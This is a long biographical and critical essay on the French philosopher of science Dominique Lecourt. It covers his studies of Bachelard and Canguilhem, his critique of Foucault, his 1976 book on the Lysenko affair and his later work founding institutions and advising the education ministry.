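# Dominique Lecourt: a French philosopher of science from Althusser's circle to the Institut Diderot

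## Student of Althusser and Canguilhem: the books on Bachelard, 1965–1974

Dominique Lecourt (1944–2022) was a French philosopher of science, an editor and a founder of academic institutions. He wrote some forty books, according to Roger-Pol Droit's obituary *Dominique Lecourt (1944-2022)*, most of them on the relation between philosophy and scientific or medical thought. He became known at 25 for a short study of the philosopher Gaston Bachelard, which he wrote as a Marxist and a pupil of Louis Althusser. His later books covered the Lysenko affair in Soviet biology, American creationism and the fear of new technology.

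### Bachelard, Canguilhem and Althusser

In 1965 Lecourt entered the École normale supérieure in Paris, which admits a small number of students each year by competitive examination. His teacher there was Althusser, a Communist philosopher who was then rereading Marx with the help of French philosophy of science. Under Althusser's influence, Lecourt also took part in the Maoist movement of those years. In 1969 he passed the agrégation, the state competition that recruits teachers for French secondary schools and that most academic philosophers in France have passed.

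This philosophy of science came mainly from Gaston Bachelard (1884–1962), who began as a post office employee, taught physics and chemistry in a lycée, and ended his career as professor of philosophy at the Sorbonne. In a later biographical sketch, *Gaston Bachelard*, Lecourt called him a legend of the Republic. Georges Canguilhem (1904–1995), a physician as well as a philosopher, succeeded him as director of the university's institute for the history of the sciences. Both men used "epistemology" in a French sense, narrower than the English one, to mean the philosophical study of the sciences, usually through their history, as distinct from any general theory of knowledge.

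Bachelard wanted to know how a science begins and advances. In *The Formation of the Scientific Mind* (1938), he argued that it advances against resistance. His term "epistemological obstacle" refers to an image or habit of thought that holds back scientific thinking, and immediate experience is the obstacle every science has to overcome. Kingston University's *Epistemological Break* uses fire as an example. Anyone can watch flames rise and wood turn to ash. Chemists explain this as oxidation, the combination of the fuel with oxygen, which nobody can see by looking at a fire. The explanation reorganizes what everyone sees within a framework that is accessible only to someone who already reasons as a chemist.

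The epistemological break is the point at which a science separates from the errors that came before it. Bachelard's word was *rupture*. The philosopher Gary Gutting found two uses of it (quoted at length in Stachel 2016, *History of Science*). He wrote that scientific knowledge breaks with common sense, as with fire, and that a new scientific theory may break with an older one, as relativity and quantum theory broke with classical physics.

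Althusser changed *rupture* to *coupure*, a cut, and applied it to Marx. In *For Marx* (1965) he argued that the young Marx still wrote within the humanist and Hegelian ideology of his time. Around 1845, in the "Theses on Feuerbach" and *The German Ideology*, Marx broke with it, and in his mature works, above all *Capital*, he founded historical materialism, a science of history. Althusser called the work behind this break "theoretical practice", in which Marx used the concepts of bourgeois political economy as raw material for new ones. This let Althusser present Marxism as a science with a prehistory of error, like chemistry. But he had trouble with the dates and kept moving the line later, until he counted little other than the late *Critique of the Gotha Programme* as fully mature. The word "cut" also suggests a single event, whereas Bachelard had described a long series of struggles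 with obstacles.

### The thesis on Bachelard

Althusser had written his own master's thesis, on Hegel, under Bachelard, and he insisted that his students know Bachelard's work. He could not direct master's theses at the École. He therefore advised Lecourt to approach Canguilhem at the Sorbonne, and Lecourt began working with Canguilhem in 1967 (Almeida, 2022, *Dominique Lecourt (February 5th, 1944 – May 1st, 2022)*). Lecourt completed the thesis in the autumn of 1968. The Paris publisher Vrin published it as *L'Épistémologie historique de Gaston Bachelard* (1969), a 111-page book with a foreword by Canguilhem.

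Lecourt's main claim is that epistemology, which he defined as the discipline that takes scientific knowledge as its object, is historical by nature. Bachelard started from the physics of his own century and asked which parts of existing philosophy could survive it, whereas philosophers had usually started from a general account of knowledge and asked whether the sciences lived up to it. The new physics had changed what counted as an object, a measurement and a proof, so no one could say what scientific knowledge is without specifying the science and the date. In Lecourt's view, this revealed the real, historical conditions in which people produce scientific knowledge, conditions that philosophers had been eager to cover up.

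He thought the dependence held in both directions, writing that "if epistemology is historical, the History of the Sciences is necessarily epistemological." A historian of chemistry, for example, needs present-day chemistry to decide which old doctrines belong to the history of chemistry. Canguilhem had made much the same point in 1963, when he wrote that the epistemologist starts from the current state of a science and works back to its beginnings.

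Two years after the book, Lecourt extended the argument to Canguilhem, his supervisor, in a preface to the Argentine translation of *The Normal and the Pathological*. "Gaston Bachelard's epistemology was historical; Georges Canguilhem's history of sciences is epistemological," he wrote. The reversal matters because, as Gingras (2010) points out in *Naming without necessity*, the noun gives the kind of work and the adjective only qualifies it. Bachelard was a philosopher who drew on history, and he wrote a full history only once, in a thesis on the propagation of heat in solids. Canguilhem wrote detailed histories of concepts, such as that of the reflex in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, with a philosophical purpose. Almeida thinks the preface did much to make later historians of science treat the two men as one lineage.

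### Earlier uses of "historical epistemology"

Lecourt said more than once that he had put forward the phrase "historical epistemology", and writers on the subject have usually credited him with it, but it is older than his book. Braunstein (2022), in *Labeling, Branding or Reality?*, traced it to the French philosopher Abel Rey, who used it in his 1907 doctoral thesis on the physical theory of his day. Brenner (2016), in *Abel Rey's historical epistemology*, gives the same date. Rey meant by it historical research into the general spirit of each science. In 1932 he founded the institute that Bachelard and Canguilhem later directed, so the phrase may have been passed down there, though this is far from certain.

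Schmidgen, in *Epistemology and History* (2012), found a later instance in a 1960 book review by the poet Michel Deguy, who wrote that for Bachelard philosophy had become "une épistémologie historique". Canguilhem used the phrase in 1963, in *L'histoire des sciences dans l'œuvre épistémologique de Gaston Bachelard*, and Lecourt eventually acknowledged that he owed it to him. Yet in an anecdote that Gingras repeats, Canguilhem objected to the title of Lecourt's thesis and asked for "histoire épistémologique" instead.

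Gingras, who thought the phrase "historical epistemology" first appeared in 1969, suggested that Lecourt had modelled it on "historical materialism". He noted that two other Marxist philosophers, Marx Wartofsky and Jerzy Kmita, arrived at it independently in the following decade. Braunstein had already argued in *Epistemology and History* that the parallel is loose, because epistemology is a discipline and materialism a doctrine, and that Rey was not a Marxist. The phrase had appeared in 1907, 1960 and 1963, so Gingras was wrong about its origin. Lecourt's contribution was to put it in a title, attach a thesis to it and spread it abroad through translations.

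### The essay on Foucault

In 1970 Lecourt reviewed Michel Foucault's new book, *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, for the Marxist journal *La Pensée*. The essay, *On the Archaeology of Knowledge*, is mostly sympathetic but hostile at the end.

Lecourt begins with the claim that Foucault's new book, though presented as a methodical restatement of his earlier work, drops that work's central term, *episteme*. In *The Order of Things* (1966), Foucault had explained the learning of each period by its episteme, an underlying arrangement that fixes what can count as knowledge at the time. (The word does return towards the end of the new book, with a new definition, so Lecourt's point holds better for the old notion than for the term.) According to Lecourt, the episteme had served Foucault well against humanist histories, in which a human subject carries knowledge forward from age to age. But it turned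 each period into a separate layer with its own laws, so that the passage from one to the next could only look like a sudden, unexplained jump. Lecourt argues that Foucault now wanted a history with neither the subject nor the jumps. He welcomes the change because Althusser's Marxists also conceived of history as a process without a subject.

Lecourt then followed Foucault in a criticism that also applied to his own teachers. Comparing the objects of a science with those of the ideology before it will reveal a break, but only describes it. Bachelard had tried to go further by tracing obstacles to images in the scientist's mind, and finally to unconscious desire, in what he called a psychoanalysis of objective knowledge. Foucault thought this brought the subject back into the account, and Lecourt agreed with him a year after publishing a book in praise of Bachelard.

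Foucault instead treats discourse as something material. His basic unit is the statement, something actually said or written, which must have "a substance, a support, a place, and a date". Lecourt stresses that this materiality is chiefly institutional. To speak as a doctor, for example, a person needs a qualification, a legal status and training that follows set norms. These give the doctor's words their authority and assign the doctor certain positions, as the one who questions, listens to or observes the patient. Discourse in this sense is a practice with rules that bind anyone who enters it. The rules define a field of knowledge (*savoir*), and a science develops within that field without abolishing it.

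If Foucault was right, Althusser could not treat ideology simply as what a science leaves behind, because ideology has a basis in institutions and continues to have effects after the science appears. Lecourt conceded that some of Althusser's statements on the matter had been "one-sided".

Lecourt complains that Foucault distinguished discursive practices from non-discursive ones, such as economic and political activity, and accepted that the former depend on the latter, but did not explain how. Lecourt collects the passages where this explanation is missing. In one, Foucault lists institutions, economic processes, patterns of behaviour, norms and techniques side by side, without indicating which determines which. In others he falls back on a metaphor, *embrayage*, the clutch of a car. When he writes that the status of doctors changed in the late eighteenth century because industrial societies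 needed healthy populations, he introduces this as something "we also know", but has no means of accounting for it.

Lecourt argued that Foucault was asking one distinction to solve three problems, all of which belonged to historical materialism:

- How does ideology depend on the economy?
- How do "practical ideologies", the notions and habits that guide people in daily life, shape "theoretical ideologies", meaning disciplines such as general grammar or natural history that called themselves sciences?
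- How does a science emerge from that whole system? Here Lecourt preferred to speak of the "irruption" of a science, which he thought a better term than a break.

Lecourt's test case was the relation between Marx and the English economist David Ricardo. Foucault held that Marx's concept of surplus value follows rules already at work in Ricardo and yet belongs to a new discursive practice. Lecourt compared this with a passage in which Marx says that Ricardo started from the conflict of class interests, mistook it for a law of nature, and so took bourgeois economics as far as it could go. Lecourt argued that Marx got further because he took the standpoint of the proletariat. He found no "class point of view" in Foucault, and concluded that Foucault's book remained a theoretical ideology and that Foucault's avoidance of Marxism was ultimately a political choice.

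Lecourt's diagnosis is convincing, since he finds the same gap at several places in the text, but his remedy is much less so. He admits that the Marxist scheme of an economic base and an ideological superstructure only describes the dependence of one on the other, and says that Marxists will have to find the mechanism some day. On this point they were no better off than Foucault. The appeal to Marx's class position does not close the gap either, because plenty of writers took the side of the workers without founding a science.

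### *Marxism and Epistemology* and its critics

Lecourt included the essay in *Pour une critique de l'épistémologie* (1972), alongside studies of Bachelard and Canguilhem. The book appeared in a series that Althusser directed. Lecourt's first book had been largely an exposition, but in this one he criticised the whole tradition from a Marxist-Leninist position, and he called one chapter "From Bachelard to historical materialism". He praised Bachelard for his close attention to physics and chemistry and for a constant "self-polemic", meaning his habit of correcting his own categories as the sciences developed. But he wanted historical materialism to explain what Bachelard could only describe.

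Both books appeared in English in one volume, *Marxism and Epistemology* (1975), translated by Ben Brewster. Lecourt wrote a new introduction to distinguish Bachelard from Thomas Kuhn, the American historian who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn held that scientists work for long periods within a shared framework, a paradigm, until anomalies cause a crisis and a new paradigm replaces the old. British commentators had seen a likeness between Kuhn and Althusser, and French ones between Kuhn and Bachelard. Lecourt thought this "completely wrong".

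Lecourt granted that Bachelard and Kuhn both saw the history of science as discontinuous, discussed the division of labour among scientists and spoke of "normality" in science. But he read Kuhn as still answering the old philosophical question of what guarantees that scientific knowledge is objective. Earlier philosophers had answered with the thinking self, and Kuhn answered with scientific communities and their laboratories. Bachelard refused the question and held that the sciences keep producing new standards of their own, which philosophers should take note of. This view leaves no room for relativism or for general doubts about the value of science. Lecourt concluded that Bachelard stood, "timidly and confusedly but indisputably", in the materialist camp and Kuhn among the idealists.

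The point about the question of guarantees is serious and marks a real difference between the two. The sorting into camps is harder to defend. Stachel recalls that the Communist physicist Jacques Solomon put Bachelard to the same test in 1942 and reached the opposite verdict, complaining that Bachelard tried to extract reality from the physicist's head, whereas physicists try to extract their ideas from reality. Gutting found enough common ground between Kuhn and the French tradition for a useful exchange. Kuhn once visited Bachelard with a letter of introduction, but Kuhn's French was poor, Bachelard would not speak English, and the visit was short.

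The most direct attack on Lecourt's reading came from a fellow Marxist in Latin America. In *G. Bachelard y la epistemología histórica* (1986), Saxe Fernández argued that Bachelard was an idealist and a dualist who never referred to Marx and seems not to have studied him. His evidence is Bachelard's idea of dialectic. Marx, like Hegel, expected a conflict of opposites to end in something new, but Bachelard wrote that science always speaks the languages of both realism and rationalism, and that every reconciliation of the two had seemed to him a compromise. Saxe Fernández admitted that he had once taken Bachelard for a spontaneous materialist. He applied a strict standard, since he credited Marx alone with creating historical epistemology, and Lecourt had already conceded part of the case. In a passage that Saxe Fernández quotes, Lecourt says that Bachelard discovered the history of scientific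 practice and at once covered it over again with a speculative idea of philosophy. Still, Bachelard's books do not mention Marx, so Lecourt had to supply the materialism himself.

Almeida, a historian at the University of Brasília, writes that Marxist researchers who opposed Latin America's dictatorships took up the ideas of Bachelard and Canguilhem after Lecourt's preface of 1971, and used them above all to reform social medicine and create a field called collective health. He makes this claim in a tribute and names none of the researchers. Evidence for Althusser's influence, at least, also comes from a hostile source. Saxe Fernández reported that it had spread widely in the region and had even harmed revolutionary practice in Mexico and Venezuela.

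Lecourt wrote one more book on Bachelard in these years, *Bachelard, ou, Le jour et la nuit* (1974), subtitled "an essay in dialectical materialism". It takes up the other half of Bachelard's work, his series of books on poetry and the imagination. The day and night of the title stand for Bachelard's two activities, his philosophy of physics and chemistry and his writing on poetry. *Bachelard et les mathématiques* (1984) objects that Lecourt made too much of a mystery of the two, since Bachelard pursued both all along. In his later sketch, Lecourt still described Bachelard as a Janus.

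While the book was in preparation, Canguilhem advised Lecourt to stop writing about other people's work and produce work of his own for others to write about. Lecourt's next book, in 1976, was about the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko. By his own account, Lecourt followed the advice for more than thirty years, until he published a small book on Canguilhem in 2008.

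## The Lysenko book of 1976 and the break with party Marxism

Lecourt first acted on Canguilhem's advice in 1976, with *Lyssenko, histoire réelle d'une "science prolétarienne"*, a book about the agronomist who drove genetics out of Soviet universities. In the English edition, *Proletarian Science?*, Lecourt (1977) promised no revelations. The Soviet archives were closed, and he worked from the same documents as earlier historians, chiefly the Soviet geneticist Zhores Medvedev and the American David Joravsky. He wanted to explain why communists had ever believed Lysenko. They had not explained this when they dropped him, and Lecourt thought a Marxist ought to be able to.

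### The affair of 1948

Trofim Lysenko won his decisive victory at a session of the Academy of Agricultural Sciences in Moscow, from 31 July to 7 August 1948. In his report he presented himself as an heir to Darwin and to Ivan Michurin, a Russian fruit grower. His opponents were the followers of Gregor Mendel, August Weismann and the American geneticist T. H. Morgan. He said they believed that chromosomes contained an immortal "hereditary substance" unaffected by conditions of life, and so denied that people could direct heredity. More than sixty speakers discussed the report, but the vote was never in doubt. Lysenko announced that the Party, the government and Stalin had already arranged the appointment of new members who supported him. The authorities allowed no genetics teaching or research for more than fifteen years afterwards.

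French readers heard the news on 26 August from the front page of *Les Lettres françaises*, a Communist literary weekly. The article linked the defeated ideas to racism "before and after Hitler", implying that biologists who preferred Mendel stood with the heirs of Nazism. From 8 to 15 September the newspaper *Combat* printed replies from scientists. The biologist Jean Rostand suggested that Lysenko's facts, if accurate, might still fit ordinary genetics. Maurice Daumas, a museum curator, wrote that the Moscow debates took science back to the age of Galileo. Jacques Monod, then head of a laboratory at the Institut Pasteur, asked how Lysenko could have gained enough power to subdue his colleagues and turn his "derisory truth" into the official one.

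Marcel Prenant was in the hardest position, as a biologist of international standing, a former partisan leader and a member of the French Communist Party's Central Committee. Looking for a compromise, he wrote that geneticists could raise the rate of mutation with radiation but could not choose the result. If Lysenko could fix a chosen character with extreme temperatures, he argued, that would be new but not absurd. The Party rejected this moderation, and Prenant fell silent and eventually left it. Georges Cogniot, in the Party's daily *L'Humanité*, answered the talk of a new Inquisition by recalling the Scopes trial in Tennessee and the American laws against teaching evolution, a subject on which Lecourt later wrote a book.

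The poet Louis Aragon took over the defence. He admitted that he was no biologist, but his confidence in Marxism made him "wish that the Michurinists are right". He reasoned that Marxists want to change the world, and Lysenko promised that people could change living nature. Lecourt credits him for putting the matter crudely. Aragon had offered a hope as a reason to prefer one theory of heredity to another, and he knew that it would not persuade anyone outside the Party.

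### The theory of the two sciences

The Party's philosophers tried to supply better grounds. Their theory of the two sciences, set out in the 1950 collection *Science bourgeoise et science prolétarienne*, starts from the premise that every science has a class character. They meant that class shapes the concepts and theories of a science, as well as the funding and organisation of research, where many people would accept its influence. On this theory, the ruling class in a class society leaves its mark on science, so nearly all the science of 1950 was "bourgeois science".

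The idea that class determines the content of a science conflicted with the view, always held by Marx's successors, that scientific knowledge is objective. It also left unclear how bourgeois science differed from bourgeois ideology, even though engineers and doctors plainly get results from "bourgeois" physics and chemistry.

The philosophers replied that the bourgeoisie had produced genuine science while it was fighting for power, because it then had an interest in knowing reality. Once it had to defend its power against the workers, it had an interest in hiding reality. In the study of heredity, they argued, it could discover nothing beyond Darwin, and everything later was ideology. Only the proletariat, which wants to transform the world, could now know it objectively, and it would begin to do so in the Soviet Union. Jean-Toussaint Desanti, the most careful of these philosophers, added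 that science is a product of labour. In his view, science is objective because it contains the part of nature that a society has already mastered, but it also expresses the outlook of the class that directs the labour.

Lecourt calls the theory absurd but grants that it had "the appearance of consistency". The theory implausibly requires the bourgeoisie to have lost its capacity for biology in the six years between *The Origin of Species* and 1865, when Mendel presented his results. It also cannot show whether a particular claim about heredity is false. A critic has to test the claim by experiment and can only then attribute any error to class.

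Lenin gave the theory no support either. He had asked scientists to take sides in philosophy, but never in science. Lecourt traced the theory to Alexander Bogdanov, a Bolshevik philosopher whom Lenin had attacked in a 1909 book. Bogdanov held that all sciences, even mathematics and logic, can be bourgeois or proletarian by nature. If Lecourt is right, the Soviet state used Lenin's name to impose a doctrine that came from his opponent.

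### Vernalization and the peasants

Lecourt divided Lysenko's career before 1948 into three periods, whereas most writers had treated him as a fraud from the start. From 1927 to 1929 Lysenko was a technician with a few farming methods, and from 1929 to 1934 he built a theory to account for them. In 1935 he joined forces with I. I. Prezent, a Party specialist in scientific method, and they presented the theory as an application of dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy, which took Lysenko still further from the practical farming in which he had first succeeded.

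His best-known technique, vernalization, shows how this happened. Winter wheat needs a cold spell before it will form ears. Farmers sow it in autumn, but on the steppe frost often killed it, and wheat sown in spring gave no grain. Lysenko proposed chilling the seed before sowing. The farmer moistens it, keeps it a degree or two above freezing (for seven or eight weeks, for one common variety) and plants it in spring. Lysenko's father tried this in Ukraine during a famine, with seed that had spent the winter in a sack under the snow, and harvested about 24 quintals a hectare, an exceptional yield. By 1935 Soviet farms were using the method on 2.1 million hectares.

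Lysenko then generalised, claiming that every plant passes through phases, each with its own requirements, first for cold and then for light. He extended the idea to heredity. Wheat that he chilled for 45 days and moved into warmth before the cold phase was over still set seed, and he claimed that plants grown from this seed would need the warmer conditions in which their parents had finished the phase. He treated good crops from chilled seed as support for this claim, although they are no evidence of what a crop will pass on to its offspring.

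Lecourt insists that vernalization worked, at least in dry regions. Medvedev had pointed out that an American, J. H. Klippart, described the same procedure in an Ohio farming report of 1857. Lecourt answers that Medvedev thereby denies Lysenko's originality but concedes that the method works. Lecourt also relies on the printed record of the 1948 session, where the geneticists attacked Lysenko's theory with great courage but did not question his harvests. When Lysenko's side asked what they had to offer farmers, they could name only polyploidy, the multiplication of a plant's chromosomes with chemicals, and trials of it had barely begun. Lecourt quotes an English farming magazine of 1947 that gave genetics no credit for creating British livestock breeds. He allows in passing that wheat and maize were a partial exception. The exception matters more than he admits, because American farmers were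 already growing hybrid maize on a large scale.

The argument from the geneticists' silence is the weakest in the book. They knew before the session that they had lost, and they could not check figures from farms that their opponents ran. Lecourt himself says that Lysenko collected his evidence by sending questionnaires to managers whose careers depended on a good answer. Still, Ticktin (1981), in *Böcker om den sovjetiska vetenskapens historia*, a hostile review of the Swedish translation, agrees with Lecourt's main point that some of the methods gave results, and explains that peasants had known them for centuries. The American biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, whose 1976 essay is the subject of Young's *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* (1978), found no sign in the statistics that Lysenko had harmed Soviet wheat yields, but this does not show that he raised them.

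Although vernalization could be useful, the government imposed it everywhere, including the wet north, where it was bound to fail. Lecourt explains this by the collectivization of the farms after 1929. Stalin treated collectivization as a technical matter, reasoning that large farms could use machines and science and would therefore produce more grain to pay for industry. Vernalization suited the policy because it required special sheds and constant supervision, which a collective farm could provide but a single peasant could not.

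But yields stagnated or fell. The regime could no longer blame the richer peasants, the kulaks, because it had already destroyed them. By 1936 Stalin was announcing that the conflicts between the remaining classes were disappearing. Since he had ruled out a political cause, the fault had to lie in technique, and socialist farming seemed to need its own agronomy, which Lysenko supplied. He could not produce all the successes demanded of him, and he ended by claiming to turn wheat into rye and pines into firs. Meanwhile, a new layer of farm managers and experts had built their careers on his methods and had strong reasons to defend them.

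This is the strongest part of the book, and Young came to much the same view through Lewontin and Levins. Young wrote that if a society ever called forth the science it needed, it did so in Soviet agriculture in the late 1920s. He adds that the state, which feared war, wanted surplus grain to export so that it could pay for heavy industry, a motive Lecourt leaves out.

### A theory of heredity with purposes in it

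In his chapter on biology, Lecourt applied what he had learned from Bachelard and Canguilhem. He asked which questions Mendel had made possible, and found that Lysenko had returned to a way of thinking that predated them. In the language of Lecourt's earlier books, Lysenko had undone an epistemological break. Darwin still supposed that every part of the body sends tiny particles to the reproductive cells. Mendel dropped this idea and followed single characters through generations of peas, counting how often each appeared. Lysenko never discussed that work. He attacked Weismann's speculations about an eternal germ plasm and attributed them to Mendel.

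Lysenko treated Darwin, whom he claimed to follow, in a similar way. He kept adaptation but rejected the struggle for existence within a species, which he considered a bourgeois idea borrowed from the economist Thomas Malthus. Lecourt replies that the two cannot be separated. For Darwin, organisms come to fit their surroundings because some survive the struggle and others do not, and nobody intends the result. Without the struggle, this fit looks as if it fulfils a purpose. Lecourt calls this "finalism", the belief that nature works towards ends.

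Lysenko's method of planting trees illustrates Lecourt's point. Lysenko advised foresters to sow seeds in dense clusters, claiming that members of one species do not compete. In 1949 Prenant asked him whether some of the young trees would have to be removed later. Lysenko said no, because "they will sacrifice themselves for the good of the species." Stalin's plan of the same period for vast shelterbelts of forest relied on this method. Lewontin and Levins estimate that cluster planting wasted a billion roubles.

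Lecourt also denied that Lysenko was a follower of Lamarck, the French naturalist usually associated with the inheritance of acquired characters. To show such inheritance, an experimenter must raise the offspring in different conditions and see whether the new character persists. Lysenko's supporters boasted of a herd of cows that gave more milk after years of rich feeding, but they fed the calves the same way. This point about method is sound, but Lecourt goes too far when he says that the Lysenkoists were "strangely discreet" about Lamarck. Young quotes Lysenko's 1948 speech, which praised "the well-known Lamarckian propositions".

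### A state ideology for intellectuals

Monod offered a simpler explanation in 1948, and again in his 1970 introduction to the French edition of Medvedev's book, blaming the "mortal decay" of socialist thought in the Soviet Union. By 1970 he also argued that genetics contradicts dialectical materialism, that Lysenko had therefore been right to see a conflict, and that Marxism was to blame for what followed. According to Lecourt, no Marxist had answered this argument.

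Lecourt conceded that Lysenko had built his mature theory in the name of dialectical materialism, but distinguished two versions of that philosophy. Lenin wrote that to know the processes of the world we must grasp them as a unity of opposites, which is advice to the investigator. In a textbook chapter of 1938, Stalin turned this advice into a law that nature obeys. If philosophers already know the general laws of nature, they can tell geneticists when their results are wrong. Lecourt admitted that the second version had a long history and that Engels's writings contain both. This makes it hard to clear Marxism as completely as he wished, although it also weakens Monod's claim that the conflict with genetics was unavoidable.

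Philosophy could not explain the timing either. Stalin's version of it had been official since the 1930s, and as late as December 1947 his spokesman Mark Mitin still refused to condemn genetics as bourgeois. Lecourt therefore argued that the state took over Lysenko's doctrine in 1948 to control the intellectuals. He meant scientists, engineers, managers and officials, who had privileges and helped to rule everyone else. The regime had declared the class struggle over in 1936, but now it announced a ferocious one in science and the arts and ordered every intellectual to choose a camp.

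Nobody had defined the opposing sides, so nobody could be sure of being on the right one. People could protect themselves only by repeating the official position and changing when it changed, which increased the pressure on everyone else. The geneticist Zhukovskii defended his science at the Moscow session. Two days later, after what he called a sleepless night, he promised to fight for Michurin's biology. The campaign soon reached quantum mechanics, relativity and the theory of the chemical bond. Lecourt says plainly that the police and the prison camps stood behind it.

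Ticktin, who edited *Critique*, a socialist journal on the Soviet Union, found the book far too philosophical and "deeply mistaken". He argued that after the war Stalin had to regain control of people who had lived under German occupation or had seen the terror relax. To do this, Stalin needed a sharp line between Soviet ideas and all others, as well as scapegoats, above all the Jews, whom the press attacked as "cosmopolitans". In Ticktin's view, Lysenko was a politician who would have used any ideology, and it made no difference whether Bogdanov had thought of the idea of two sciences first, since Stalin would probably have invented it himself. Ticktin is unfair to say that Lecourt overlooked the attack on the other sciences, but he does explain why it came after the war. Lecourt describes very well how the ideology trapped people but says little about why the state needed it in 1948.

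Lecourt's best evidence against a purely personal explanation is Lysenko's long survival. The shelterbelts had failed by 1952, Stalin died in 1953, and in 1955 Lysenko had to resign as president of the Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Yet he received the Order of Lenin in 1958 and was president again in 1961. He lost his institute only in 1965, after Khrushchev's fall. For Lecourt, this proves that Lysenko had roots in the farm bureaucracy and in a policy that nobody dared to re-examine. Some details fit Ticktin's account better. Khrushchev's maize campaign depended on hybrid breeding, which Lysenko had opposed for years, but he went along with it.

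Medvedev had compared the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov with Galileo. Vavilov founded the academy that Lysenko later ran and gathered more than 150,000 plant varieties and species from around the world. The police arrested him in 1940, and he died in captivity. Lecourt disputed none of this but observed that in 1948 the Communists had cast Lysenko as Galileo. Because both sides used the comparison, it explains little about how Lysenko's side won, although scientists were arrested on only one side.

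### Althusser's preface and Lecourt's politics

Althusser wrote the preface, "Unfinished History", and aimed it at his own party. He wrote that Communists say Marx gave them a science of history, yet they cannot explain their own mistakes. The Soviet leaders had reduced Stalin's crimes to "violations of socialist legality", and French Communists had similarly stopped talking about two sciences and moved on. Althusser held that an error corrected in silence persists, because people who have not understood its causes can correct only its visible effects. He also argued that silence on this scale was a political choice, since the Soviet regime still needed the practices that an inquiry would expose, and he said outright that the camps still existed.

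The record contradicts Althusser in one respect, because Soviet biologists restored genetics, with new textbooks and courses, without a Marxist analysis coming first. He would have answered that this was only the visible part of the problem, and that Stalin's version of Marxist philosophy was still in place. Lecourt quotes a Soviet philosopher who, in 1971, was trying to prove that Lenin had foreseen the results of genetics.

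Young grouped Althusser with the liberals, who learned from the Lysenko affair only that science and ideology should not mix. Young wanted a history that began with the economy. His criticism is partly fair to Althusser's preface, but it hardly applies to Lecourt's chapter on the peasants.

With this book Lecourt broke with the Communist parties and their official philosophy, but he did so as a Marxist. He wrote of what "we Marxist philosophers" owed to the past, and repeated Althusser's view that Marxist philosophy had still to be constructed. Droit reports that Lecourt's Maoist commitments lasted into the 1970s, and the book supports this. Lecourt names Mao beside Lenin as a model of critical thinking, and takes part of his account of collectivization from Charles Bettelheim's study of Soviet class struggles. Yet Ticktin thought Lysenko's theory was little more than an extreme form of voluntarism,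 the faith in willpower that Mao and his followers practised. Lecourt attacked Stalin's voluntarism but did not look for it in Mao.

Lecourt did become more critical of Lenin. In *Une crise et son enjeu* (1973), a study of Lenin's position in philosophy, he defended Lenin's reply to some physicists and philosophers of around 1900. They had concluded that "matter had disappeared", because the old mechanical idea of it could not account for irreversible processes such as the flow of heat. Lenin replied that only the scientific concept of matter was changing. Four years later, Lecourt criticised Lenin in an essay on Bogdanov, which is included in the English edition of the Lysenko book. Lenin had wanted to bring the American system of timed and divided factory labour to Russia, as if it were a neutral science of organisation. Lecourt wrote that Lenin agreed with Bogdanov on this almost word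 for word, and for that reason could never properly refute him. Lecourt now traced back to Lenin the belief in technique that he blamed for Lysenko's rise.

The Lysenko book has a preface by Althusser and takes its account of ideology from him, so Almeida seems to place Lecourt's independence from Althusser's lessons too early in dating it to this book. *Dissidence ou révolution?* (1978), on the French debate about Soviet dissidents, still belongs to the political writing of these years. After Althusser killed his wife in 1980, Lecourt became his legal representative. Lecourt's state doctorate, *L'Ordre et les Jeux* (1981), deals with logical positivism, whose proponents wanted to model philosophy on logic and the natural sciences. François Dagognet, a doctor and philosopher like Canguilhem, supervised the thesis. Lecourt had already cited him in the Lysenko book as the historian who recognized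 Michurin's merits as a plant breeder.

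## Professor, editor and founder of institutions, 1984–2012

In the late 1970s Lecourt taught at the university in Amiens, where he and Bernard Rousset created a philosophy of science course for first- and second-year science students. He recalls this in a footnote to *L'enseignement de la philosophie des sciences* (1999), his report to the education minister. In another footnote he says that he had questioned several hundred physics students at Paris 7 over ten years, so he had probably moved there by 1989. In *Dominique Lecourt*, a short profile published in a Finnish journal around 1993, Rahkonen describes him as professor of the philosophy of science at Paris 7. Lecourt also held several public posts in the 1980s.

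### The Collège international de philosophie and the ministry

When the Socialists came to power in 1981, French philosophers had been arguing since 1968 about how schools should teach their subject and even about what counts as philosophy. According to Fabula, a French website for literary research, the universities did their best to ignore the argument, and philosophers wanted somewhere else to pursue it. Jean-Pierre Chevènement, the minister for research, invited four of them to design such a place: Lecourt, François Châtelet, Jean-Pierre Faye and Jacques Derrida, the philosopher of deconstruction. The result was the Collège international de philosophie, which Droit dates to 1984 and Rahkonen to 1983. The four published their plan as *Le Rapport bleu* in 1998.

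*Lecourt Dominique*, a biography from the Lycée Buffon, his old school in Paris, gives the fullest list of Lecourt's posts. It lists him as a technical adviser to the education minister in 1984–85. Chevènement took over that ministry in July 1984, so Lecourt was probably working for him again. In 1985 Lecourt took charge of the national centre for correspondence courses, and from 1986 to 1988 he was rector of the Centre national d'enseignement à distance, the state's distance-learning service.

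From 1984 to 2004 he also chaired the Association Diderot, a small body that tried to bring academic work on science to companies, journalists and the public. From the mid-1990s it published the Forums Diderot, a series of debates it organised with a research centre at Paris 7.

### Philosophy for scientists and doctors

In February 1999 the education minister, Claude Allègre, a geochemist, asked Lecourt to examine how universities taught the philosophy of science to science and medical students, and to propose improvements. From March to July Lecourt toured the universities and held long meetings with scientists, doctors and philosophers. He preferred this to a questionnaire because he wanted to start a movement as well as describe the situation. He finished his report that September, although some bibliographies date it to 2000. He claimed that most scientists welcomed the plan, but by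 his own account everyone at the meetings was already involved in this kind of teaching, which weakens the claim.

Lecourt argued that science degrees had become a training in calculation and technique, which often rewarded docile students over inventive ones. Graduates were unprepared for the public's questions about cloning or genetically modified crops. He thought this helped to explain why fewer students were choosing science, in France and abroad. He reasoned that low pay and the fear of unemployment could not fully explain the decline, since French students were crowding into psychology and sports science, which they were unlikely to have chosen for the job prospects.

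Lecourt expected opponents of the plan to object that the timetable was already full. He answered, drawing on Bachelard, that a science advances by correcting its concepts and connecting more phenomena with fewer principles, so a teacher who only piles up results gives students a false picture of it. Pierre-Henri Gouyon, a geneticist at Orsay, told him that universities could usefully replace half the courses of the first two years with reading. Biology students were memorising many formulas they would never need, while hardly anyone taught them the theory of evolution.

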